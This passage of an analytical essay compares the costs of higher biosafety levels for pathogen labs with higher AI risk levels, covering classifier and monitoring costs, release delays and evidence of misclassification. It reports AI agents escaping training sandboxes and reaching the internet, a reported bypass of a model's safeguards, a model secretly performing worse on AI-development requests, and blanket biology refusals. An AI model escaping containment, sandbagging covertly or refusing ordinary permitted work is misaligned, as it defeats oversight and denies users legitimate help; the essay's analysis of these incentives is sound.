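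Funding for pathogen research depends on political interest, which is hard to predict. It rose after the 2001 anthrax attacks and again with COVID-19, but the NIH research budget fell by more than 20 per cent after inflation between 2003 and 2013, according to Building Design+Construction. NIH also suspended some pathogen grants in 2025. A university that builds during a boom may have to maintain an expensive laboratory that nobody uses. Flad has a commercial reason to stress this risk because it designs laboratories that can switch between BSL-2 and BSL-3, but the budget history supports its concern.

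The dual-use label seems to carry more stigma than a high-containment laboratory does. Safety staff told Berger and colleagues that some researchers took offence when a committee asked them to defend the value of their work, and that a few gave up experiments with listed agents to avoid the review. Institutions can even advertise a BSL-3 laboratory. Washington State University's *WSU receives funding to upgrade infectious disease lab* (2023) announces a $1.36 million upgrade and describes the laboratory as one of only a handful on the West Coast. For such an institution, the benefit of the higher level, B in the decision rule, may be somewhat above zero.

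### One project at two universities

In this hypothetical example, an investigator with a $500,000 grant plans a two-year project with two staff that could be either BSL-2 or BSL-3. At BSL-3, each staff member would enter the containment room four times a week for 100 weeks. They would run two autoclave loads a week.

For a university that already has a BSL-3 laboratory, the extra cost is taken from the Nebraska prices. For a university with only BSL-2 space, the example uses Michigan State's construction budget and assumes a 2,000-square-foot laboratory, the low end of the range that an architect at Flad told Tradeline was typical for a renovation. The difference in running costs is $61 per square foot a year, according to Tradeline's 2012 figures.

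| Extra cost of BSL-3 over two years | University with a BSL-3 laboratory | University with only BSL-2 space |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $0 | $3,500,000 |
| Room rental or extra running costs | $12,600 | $244,000 |
| Project fee | $1,050 | $0 |
| 800 entries at $10.50 | $8,400 | Not estimated |
| 200 autoclave loads at $15.75 | $3,150 | Not estimated |
| Total | $25,200 | $3,744,000 |

The second total is about 150 times the first, for the same experiments on the same microbe. These totals exclude lost time. If changing clothes on the way in and out took half an hour per visit, each staff member would lose 200 hours over the two years, or five working weeks. If building took 17 months, the investigator without a laboratory would have seven months of her grant left.

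No sensible university would build a BSL-3 laboratory for this project alone. It could send the investigator to another institution, ask her to use a weakened strain, or give up the project. The most it would lose by insisting on BSL-3 is therefore the $500,000 grant. Under the decision rule, if the expected loss from wrongly choosing BSL-2 is between $25,200 and $500,000, the university with a BSL-3 laboratory will choose BSL-3 and the other will choose BSL-2. The $440,000 in the earlier example falls within that range.

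The gap narrows if many projects share the building. With five investigators using it continuously for 20 years, construction and extra running costs would come to about $119,000 per two-year project. The pressure to choose BSL-2 is therefore likely to be strongest for the first few projects that need the higher level, before there are enough to justify building a laboratory.

Once a university has built a high-containment laboratory, the incentive to under-classify work may reverse. Most running costs continue when the rooms are empty, so each additional user brings in fees at little extra expense, and a manager with spare rooms has a reason to welcome borderline projects. Moving those projects to a higher containment level isn't always safer. The National Academies' *Identifying Areas for Possible Action (Breakout Sessions)* warns that unnecessary precautions tempt workers to bypass the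 safeguards.

### Who pays

The investigator proposes the containment level, but her institution normally pays for the building. At Michigan State, the provost, the research office and two research units were to supply the $3.5 million or repay the debt. Institutions also pay for most security and staff vetting. Debra Sharpe, a compliance director, told Katsnelson in 2008 that the cost of construction "doesn't even hold a candle" to the cost of upkeep, and that no federal source paid for maintenance.

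A higher containment level takes more of the investigator's time and adds fees that she pays from her grant. The funder supplies that money, but if the grant is fixed, spending on room rental leaves less for experiments. Research budgets also covered the validation of inactivation methods, because institutions treated it as part of the research. Where an institution has no laboratory at the required level, the investigator's largest risk is that it refuses to build one. She could then lose the whole project, even though she would not have paid for the construction herself.

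Funders sometimes pay for higher containment. The Scientist reported that after 2001, Congress approved plans for NIH to spend up to $500 million on new biosafety space. Contract laboratories that test drugs against select agents pass their security costs on to the government in higher fees, so a stricter level costs them little. But such support can end abruptly. Outside partners paid all the running costs of the Ugandan laboratory until their studies finished in 2011, after which it depended on fees from other research projects.

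Members of the biosafety committee pay none of these costs, but most of them work for the institution that does. One anonymous respondent to ABSA's surveys described "negotiation" between scientists and management over safety levels and wanted a national minimum that nobody could lower to save on "production costs". This is a single complaint, and the mention of production suggests a manufacturer more than a university. But in a company, the managers who would have to pay for stricter containment may also employ the safety officer who asks for it.

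## What a higher risk level costs an AI developer

A university that moves a project to BSL-3 spends most of the extra money on laboratory space. An AI developer that gives a model a higher risk level pays for computing and staff, but it may lose more money by releasing the model late or selling a restricted version. Developers have published figures for some of the computing costs but very little about the rest.

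### Filters have become cheaper

Under ASL-3, Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers that check every conversation, so their cost grows with sales. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a pair of classifiers, one checking the user's request and the other checking the answer as it appeared. Together they added 23.7 per cent to the cost of inference (running a finished model to produce answers) and raised refusals on Anthropic's chat service by 0.38 percentage points.

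In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three replacements. An "exchange classifier" checked each answer together with the question, which made it harder for disguised requests to get through but increased the computation needed for filtering by half. A two-stage version screened everything with a small model and sent about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The final version replaced the small model with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already produces while it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger model.

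| Filter | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 per cent in the last row is a share of the cost of the older pair of filters, not of the cost of running the model. If the older pair still added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, the final version would add about 0.8 per cent (0.035 × 23.7), which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent. The saving did not obviously weaken the filter. Paid attackers found one serious hole in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older pair. However, one hole is too few to estimate a precise rate, and the researchers all work for Anthropic.

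A company that spends $1 billion a year on inference would have paid $237 million for the 2025 filter and would pay about $10 million for the new one. Even the new cost is far more than the $440,000 that the party choosing the risk level in the invented example expected to lose by choosing the lower level, so that party would still choose it.

### Monitoring costs more

In August 2026 OpenAI made it compulsory to monitor models for unauthorised actions during evaluations and reinforcement learning (training through repeated attempts at tasks, which strengthens whatever earns a reward) that involve tools. The rule covers any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most advanced model in use. As a model works, detectors check its internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and send suspicious cases to larger automated reviewers, which examine its reasoning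 and actions. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated the monitoring overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. The figure doesn't support Constantin's description of the overhead as "a fifth of the machine", because training also uses computing to update the model after its attempts, and the company does other work outside the monitored runs. If $60 million of a $100 million training run went to generating attempts, monitoring would add $12 million, or 12 per cent of the cost of the run.

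OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system covers all frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations, and internal use of the coding tool Codex. By November, OpenAI was also monitoring its frontier models in most external settings. The total cost of monitoring has therefore probably risen, unless the overhead fell sharply.

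Most of that cost is not specific to the Critical grade, because OpenAI also monitors GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model. The possible Critical grade added a narrower requirement on 7 August, when OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's inference with tools, including work outside training and evaluation.

OpenAI's monitoring costs far more than Anthropic's filter, partly because its task is harder. The filter checks conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's reviewers have to decide whether a long series of actions, most of them ordinary programming, includes an attempt to steal data or defeat a safeguard. Both systems start with cheap detectors inside the model, so monitoring may become cheaper in the same way, but OpenAI has not yet shown that it has.

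### Staff and security

In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. They came from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore gave up whatever work those teams would otherwise have finished, a loss that no safety budget would record. The company also promised a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks.

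Security against theft mainly protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to copy. On 7 August OpenAI announced stronger weight protection and encryption for its more capable models, along with isolated test environments, but did not state their cost. Eleven days later it wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Engineers had to review workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

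Some of this spending is hard to assign to a risk level. A company would protect valuable models from competitors even if the models were harmless, so C, the cost of the higher level, should include only the additional protection that level requires.

### Which delays came from the level

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to stop work or withdraw models during 2026, but a risk level caused only some of these interruptions. The table's source for the September stoppage is IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November safety statement.

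| What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | From July, with a limited return "fairly quickly" | Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
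| Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical grade |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September |
| Public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | US export controls after a reported way round its safeguards |

Only the cost in the Astra row clearly results from the higher risk level. By 1 September, OpenAI was describing the two-week pause only as following the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI had some incentive to say this, since planning to tighten standards looks better than having to fix a failure.

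In the decision rule, the cost of a higher level counts against choosing it, while the cost of an incident is part of the harm that a wrongly low level may cause. Adding all of OpenAI's lost weeks to C would therefore overstate the pressure to under-classify, because some of those weeks are a reason for more caution.

Monitoring may also prevent some harm. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. But early detection doesn't necessarily spare the developer a long pause. In September the system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI still stopped its most capable models for 11 days.

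Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the possible Critical grade had led OpenAI to expand safety testing. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release 25 days later, on 1 September. Those 25 days are a rough upper estimate of the delay the possible grade caused in that period, because OpenAI would have spent some of them testing Astra anyway.

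### What a month's delay might be worth

A month's delay matters more when the leading developer changes often. As a rough estimate, suppose that a developer holds first place on a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many tests, for a median of about seven weeks. A developer that would have led for 49 days but releases its model 30 days late leads for 19 days if its rival keeps to schedule, a loss of about 61 per cent. A two-week delay would shorten its time in first place by 29 per cent.

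Some leads are much shorter than the median of 49 days. If a lead is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has lasted, a 30-day delay creates a roughly 35 per cent chance (1 − 2^(−30/49)) that a rival overtakes the model before its release and the developer never leads.

How much revenue a developer loses by giving up first place depends on how much customers care about it. If a company with revenue of $20 billion a year earned 5 per cent more while it led, the lead would be worth $1 billion a year. Losing it for 30 days would cost about $82 million, roughly twice the hypothetical $40 million cost of the higher level. If customers switched only when their contracts came up for renewal, the loss could be close to zero.

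The estimate also assumes that competitors don't slow down. If the leading developers slow down together, each loses revenue for a time but may keep its position relative to the others. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that their September pause hurt the company competitively. They argued for common standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Their admission supports the view that pausing puts a developer at a disadvantage, but it concerns a pause after an incident, and the article gives no figure for the loss.

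If a developer delays the release of a finished model by a month, the model earns nothing from customers in that time, though staff may be able to use it. Pausing a training run delays later models, but engineers can prepare other work in the meantime. OpenAI continued smaller experiments while its largest run was on hold, so the hold probably hurt the company less than stopping all work for the same period would have.

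### Selling a restricted model

Developers can shorten a delay by releasing a model with some of its abilities blocked. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. When Fable's filters detect a restricted request, they send it to a less capable model. Mythos, which has fewer filters, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

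When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by "weeks or months", so the company accepted many wrong refusals instead. In August it retrained the filter. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. But the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable for much of their work. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists looser filters.

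Restrictions also lower a model's measured performance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable passed about 8 per cent of the tasks in the testing company Artificial Analysis's index to a weaker model. Most of these were science questions, and Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI, another testing company, recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

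These rates are far above the 0.05 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues measured in everyday traffic on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a narrow filter for weapons. Test questions also include more advanced science than ordinary conversations do. Even so, a filter can become much cheaper to run while the developer restricts more requests. For Fable's cyber safeguards, Anthropic deliberately blocked a wider range of probably harmless requests than at any earlier launch, because the model was more dangerous without those safeguards.

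OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to only a small group of testers at first, although it had particular reason to sell them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Wider access for defenders was to follow through Daybreak Blue, the broader of two access tiers that ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* describes.

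OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When software calls Astra directly, the task stops, which could be costly for a business that has left it running overnight.

Customers bear some of these costs. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before any answer appears, but not for those its cyber filter blocks at that stage. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on the company's safeguards, and Anthropic applies it only to categories where it says wrong refusals are rarest. A biologist may still pay for a harmless question and get no answer.

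Excessive restrictions can also harm people who aren't customers. Alex Goller, of the security company Illumio, told ITPro that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the July incident. Such harm to defenders is an externality, and a developer that considers only its own lost sales will ignore much of it, just as it may ignore much of the harm from a low risk level. Blocked defenders, however, have more reason to complain than future victims who don't yet know they will be attacked.

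### Alarm among customers and governments

Customers objected strongly when they learned that Fable 5 would, without telling the user, deliberately perform worse on requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and arranged to visibly redirect flagged requests to another model. The blogger Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals. Much of the anger was about the secrecy, which the company could have avoided without relaxing the safeguard.

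A government can add to the cost of selling a dangerous model, as Fable's withdrawal in June shows. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the United States imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

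Anthropic later found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. If that is right, the government responded severely to Fable for something other models could already do. Officials may have acted because they knew what the model could do without its filters and did not want to wait for a worse failure. A developer that saw this might hesitate to announce that its next model was more dangerous. It might equally conclude that it needed better filters, since the government acted on a reported bypass and not on the model's risk level.

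To get both models back on sale, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company then promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers and significant computing power.

Lawmakers also stepped up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) links that effort to security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as well as to the news about Astra. Those incidents would have alarmed Congress even if OpenAI had graded Astra High.

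The effect on investors is harder to isolate because they will judge a disclosure, such as Anthropic's about automated research, along with everything else they learn about the company. A high risk level may lead them to expect delays and restrictions, which could offset its publicity value.

### Why the cost jumps at Critical

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. The company can keep training the model while staff finish those safeguards. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

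The step from High to Critical is larger in some categories than in others. For biological weapons, High requires security controls, plus protection against misuse before external release. For AI self-improvement, High requires only security controls, while Critical requires the same halt as in the other categories. A self-improvement model is High if it gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineering assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. These definitions are far apart, and a developer whose model is near the Critical threshold has the most to gain by calling it High.

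When the cost of safeguards jumps at a threshold, a developer has a very strong reason to distort results near that threshold but little reason to distort most others. Suppose a model's danger is scored from 0 to 100 and each point adds $5 million to the cost of safeguards. A developer that reports 69 instead of 71 saves $10 million. If safeguards instead cost nothing below 70 points and $350 million at 70 or above, the same two-point error saves $350 million, while reporting 88 instead of 90 saves nothing.

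Results near a risk threshold are the easiest to dispute. Staff can reasonably disagree about whether a test was realistic or whether an expert helped the model too much, so a borderline result can change without anyone falsifying anything. Outsiders can't check for this by looking for an unusual cluster of models just below each threshold, as economists do with incomes just below a tax threshold. There are too few frontier models, and each model's risk level depends on several tests and expert judgements rather than a single score.

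OpenAI's restrictions have increased abruptly at set risk levels since its first framework in 2023. That version allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to further develop only those that scored "high" or lower. Better safeguards could lower the score. In the 2025 version, the level describes what a model can do, and safeguards determine whether the company may proceed. This gives outsiders a clearer account of the danger, but a developer can no longer lower the level by making the model safer to use.

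Astra's Critical grade was less disruptive than an indefinite halt. By 18 August, some of the model's training and evaluation already met the stricter controls. The grade delayed parts of the project by weeks and led to restrictions after release. It would have been far more disruptive if OpenAI had needed a year to devise adequate controls.

A developer can reduce the jump in costs by preparing before a model reaches the threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. Choosing a lower grade cannot recover money a developer has already spent, so preparing early leaves less to save by under-classifying the model when staff have to decide.

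### The cost of the next model

A developer's first model at a new risk level is likely to be the most expensive, like a university's first BSL-3 project. The developer can adapt its filters and use the same secure computing clusters for later models. Since releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February, OpenAI has built each set of cyber safeguards on the previous one. A more capable model may need stronger protection, which limits the savings, but honestly classifying a later model at the same level should cost less.

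Anthropic's sales also suggest that a developer can bear the cost of a higher risk level. Its revenue has kept growing since it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

Revenue growth does not show that the protections were cheap, however, because demand for AI was rising quickly. A company whose revenue grew by $20 billion might have grown by $22 billion without restrictions, and that $2 billion would be part of C even though it would not appear in the accounts as a loss. A better test would compare the change in Fable's use for health and biology questions after the August update with the change in its other uses over the same weeks. Anthropic has the data to do this, and the result would show how many customers its filters had been turning away.

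## Which way laboratories' classifications have erred

The best way to find out whether laboratories set biosafety levels too low or too high would be to have independent experts reclassify a few hundred approved projects and count the differences in each direction. Nobody appears to have done this. The evidence comes from one historical episode, a dispute inside NIH, some counts of referrals and an incomplete record of accidents. Much of it concerns the gain-of-function and dual-use labels, which are separate from the biosafety level.

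### The rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape and spread. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and in 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume them safely.

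NIH's 1976 guidelines set out four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which resemble today's biosafety levels. For many experiments, researchers also had to use a weakened strain of bacterium that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and NIH prohibited some experiments.

In experiments published in 1979, researchers tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Other work suggested that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with K-12.

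Biologists did overestimate the danger, as people often point out when citing this history, but whether they over-classified the work depends on the evidence available at the time. In 1976 nobody had done the polyoma experiment, so a level that looks absurdly strict today may have been a fair response to ignorance. Keeping the same rules after the evidence came in would have been over-classification, but NIH changed them fairly quickly.

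The episode is also weak evidence of how laboratories classify their own work, because a national agency set the containment levels. It does show that scientists will sometimes ask for restrictions on themselves, though these scientists were under unusual public attention and had reason to worry that politicians would impose worse ones.

Researchers also benefited when the recombinant DNA rules were relaxed, so the change could be read as a result of pressure. The polyoma experiment makes that reading less convincing, because it could have confirmed the fears. Still, recombinant DNA is famous partly because the fears faded, so we can't use this one case to estimate how often early caution turns out to be excessive.

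### The list of suspended projects in 2025

More recently, NIH staff and their superiors judged some projects differently. On 5 May 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place. On 18 June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would suspend domestic projects that met the order's definition and would accept no requests for exceptions.

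NIH gave the institutions it funds 12 days, until 30 June, to review their own research and report any dangerous projects the agency had missed. NIH does not appear to have published their answers, which would be useful evidence about self-classification, especially if compared with an outside review of the same projects.

According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH director's office asked staff at NIAID, the agency's infectious-disease institute, to identify projects that could fall under the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research. The staff did so, but then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects qualified and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

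NIH suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 were for work on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment and prevention of tuberculosis and HIV. The group also cites a report in *Science* that Memoli, in a letter to the White House, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The group says the *Washington Post* found that he had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe.

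NIH's leaders thought NIAID's staff had left out projects that belonged on the list. If the leaders were right that these projects were hazardous, and not only that the instructions covered them, then people close to the research had classified it too low. NIAID funds the scientists who do this research, and its staff may have wanted to protect good projects from a pause with no exceptions. The staff also knew the science better than most people who might have checked their work.

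Treatment Action Group thinks NIH's leadership classified the work as more hazardous than it is. It says most of the suspended tuberculosis studies use common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. Some aim to weaken the bacterium. NIH flagged 12 of the studies under the listed outcome that covers resistance to drugs and other treatments.

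A scientist who grows tuberculosis bacteria in the presence of an antibiotic until resistant ones appear has arguably produced that outcome. But the definition also requires that the work could cause significant harm to society. An escape would add little danger if many patients already carry strains with the same resistance, but more if the drug still works almost everywhere. Someone has to examine each project to tell these cases apart, and Memoli objected to the staff doing so at that stage.

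The group also points out that every suspended award had passed peer review and complied with existing biohazard rules. This offers limited reassurance because the 2014 federal dual-use policy covered only 15 agents, which did not include the tuberculosis bacterium. An investigator could therefore have followed every rule without having to consider the question the executive order raised.

The staff may have agreed with Memoli about more of the tuberculosis projects than one would expect from the argument. If he added nearly a dozen, and the total was at least 22, about ten were already on the staff's shorter list. The two counts come from different sources and may not be exactly comparable. But if they are, the group's complaint that the definition was too broad applies to some of the staff's choices as well as his.

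The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations alarmed by the suspensions, arguing that the paused work included research "long recognized as essential to public health". The letter is good evidence that many scientists objected, but useful research can also be dangerous, and these organisations represent people whom a pause harms.

The staff and Memoli were also answering different questions. The staff listed projects that met the definition, while Memoli listed projects that could meet it, which is closer to a precautionary designation. Memoli's list should be longer, so the difference in length does not prove that either side made a mistake.

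Independent review of the projects that the staff removed and Memoli restored could settle the dispute. If reviewers found that several were dangerous, that would show the staff had under-classified them. If reviewers cleared all of them on evidence already in the grant applications, that would show the staff were right, and the remaining question would be whether a broad pause was a sensible way to gain time.

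No such review appears to have happened. On 28 July 2026, more than a year after the suspensions, NIH still had the flagged projects on hold. A broad list does little harm if reviewers clear the harmless projects within weeks. After a year, a harmless project may have lost its graduate students and be close to the end of its grant.

An earlier pause in funding high-risk virus research made it easier to correct classifications. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the three-year moratorium, which ended in December 2017, covered 21 publicly funded projects. When it ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, noted that some projects had been able to go ahead during it after careful review, according to Michigan Medicine's *Walking the Tightrope Between Risk and Reward in Studying Deadly Viruses*. This would be evidence of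 over-classification if the reviewers decided that the original list was too broad, but not if they accepted a real hazard because the research was valuable.

### Why so few projects reach federal review

If laboratories and funders tend to classify work too low, we would expect them to send too few projects for special review. The number they send is small. Since 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services has had a process for reviewing proposed research that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. By July 2025, the National Institutes of Health had referred four projects to it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable for funding, and the department did not fund the fourth.

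NIH officials also told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list. Dividing four by this number would produce a figure that means very little, because much research on listed agents, such as work on a diagnostic test, does nothing to make them more dangerous, and some viruses that could cause a pandemic are not on the list. The yearly figures also count multi-year projects more than once.

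Four referrals could mean that very few scientists propose such experiments or that NIH staff read the definition narrowly. Researchers may also remove the risky part before the department sees it. When a NIAID committee finds that a proposal needs the department's review, it can let the researchers choose between going through the review, changing or removing the relevant work, and submitting a new proposal. A researcher who drops one experiment to avoid months of waiting has made the project safer, but the project isn't counted as a referral.

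The results of the four reviews are weak evidence that NIH set a high bar for referral. If staff had referred every borderline case, the department would probably have returned some unchanged, but all four projects were either changed or not funded. However, four cases are too few to support much, and a panel of experts can find something to improve in almost any project.

The definitions may also have led staff to classify proposals inconsistently. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that people would identify these proposals more consistently. By December 2025 HHS had not done so.

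Twice a year, HHS agencies have had to report to a White House adviser how many projects use a listed agent, how many of those they reasonably expect to produce one of the seven dual-use effects, and how many meet the full definition of dual-use research of concern. These figures are not public, but they would help show whether so few projects are classified as research of concern because hazards are rare or because the definition is read narrowly.

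Suppose 250 projects use a listed agent, 40 of them are likely to produce a listed effect, and officials apply the label to two. Officials have then used their judgement to exclude 38 projects, and an outsider should ask to see some of them. If only three projects were likely to produce a listed effect and officials labelled two, the hazard is probably rare, unless somebody underestimated the effects earlier. GAO recommended that HHS publish more about its reviews, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

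Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs its own laboratories, told GAO that the agency had not denied funding or approval to any pathogen research because of the risks. However, committees at FDA, CDC and NIH withhold approval until researchers have dealt with the committees' concerns. A committee that demanded changes to half of its projects and eventually approved them all would still report no refusals.

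A random audit would be more informative than any of these counts, and results from one may exist in a few years. Suppose that 500 projects were not referred to the department and that 20 of them should have been, five times the number NIH actually sent. An audit of 50 projects would still miss all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. An audit of 125, or a quarter of the projects, is the largest that the July 2026 policy allows, and it would miss all 20 only about 0.3 per cent of the time, provided the auditors recognised qualifying projects.

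People often cite two public disputes as examples of under-classification. An NIH committee allowed experiments with modified bat coronaviruses in Wuhan in 2016 despite concerns, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. People still disagree about whether the work was gain-of-function research. In 2022, Boston University scientists put the Omicron variant's spike protein onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. Their own biosafety committee had approved the work, but NIH officials complained that the university had not consulted them first.

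### What accident records miss

Accident records are limited both by the rarity of accidents and by reporting rules that depend on the laboratory's assigned level. Under the current guidelines, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026), an institution must immediately report overt exposures at BSL-2, and both overt and potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4.

If a tube leaks in a centrifuge and nobody knows whether the technician inhaled anything, the institution must tell NIH immediately if the work is at BSL-3, but at BSL-2 it may decide that there was no overt exposure and that the leak was not significant enough to report.

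If two laboratories did the same work with the same pathogen and each had ten such leaks, the one at BSL-3 would send ten reports and the one at BSL-2 might send none. Someone comparing the reports would conclude that the BSL-2 laboratory was safer. An institution that under-classifies a project therefore reduces the number of reports that could reveal its mistake.

The draft policy NIH published in August 2026 would keep this difference. Institutions would report any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4 to NIH, but would report an exposure at BSL-2 only if it led to treatment specific to the agent, beyond basic first aid. They would report confirmed or potential infections at any level. They would also have to post their incident reports online, including those not sent to NIH, so outsiders could compare accidents at different levels more fairly. Minor spills of low-risk agents would generally remain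 unreported.

Some laboratory infections go unrecorded because nobody recognises them. A technician who catches a respiratory virus at work may have no symptoms, or may assume she caught it from her children. Scientists cannot always tell later whether an infection came from a laboratory, because some laboratory changes to a pathogen look just like natural ones, as GAO notes.

GAO found no source identifying an accident, infection or outbreak definitively caused by gain-of-function research of concern. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed could not name one, and the eighth believed that such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". The lack of confirmed accidents is only mildly reassuring, because accidents would be rare even if the assigned levels were somewhat too low.

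Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate, because calculating one also requires knowing how many people do each kind of work and for how many hours. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government and assess their combined risk, including that of privately funded research. By December 2025, nobody had set up such a body. The July 2026 policy covers federally supported research, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that an interagency group will explore what to do about private work.

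People also keep quiet about accidents they do recognise, because they may fear blame, lost time or an investigation of the whole laboratory. NIH seems to share this concern, because its draft would create a national centre to collect confidential reports of near-misses and procedural problems. NIH promises not to use these reports to punish an institution or cut its funding, unless the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment.

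The centre could collect reports of many events that now go unrecorded, but institutions could choose whether to report, so a careful one might send 50 reports while a careless one sent none. They could also choose how much scientific detail to include, and could leave out the agent, the procedure or the assigned biosafety level. Analysts would need all three to learn whether the level was wrong.

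Another part of the draft, which would require institutions to report compliance violations at every biosafety level, could be more useful for studying classification. Reportable violations would include failing to get NIH's approval before lowering containment. The reports would document some classification errors that caused no accident, but not cases in which a committee followed the correct procedure and chose the wrong level.

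### Whether assessors agree

Nobody appears to have measured how often two assessors assign a project the same level. The trial Cena-Diez proposed, with a target kappa of 0.60, has not yet been run.

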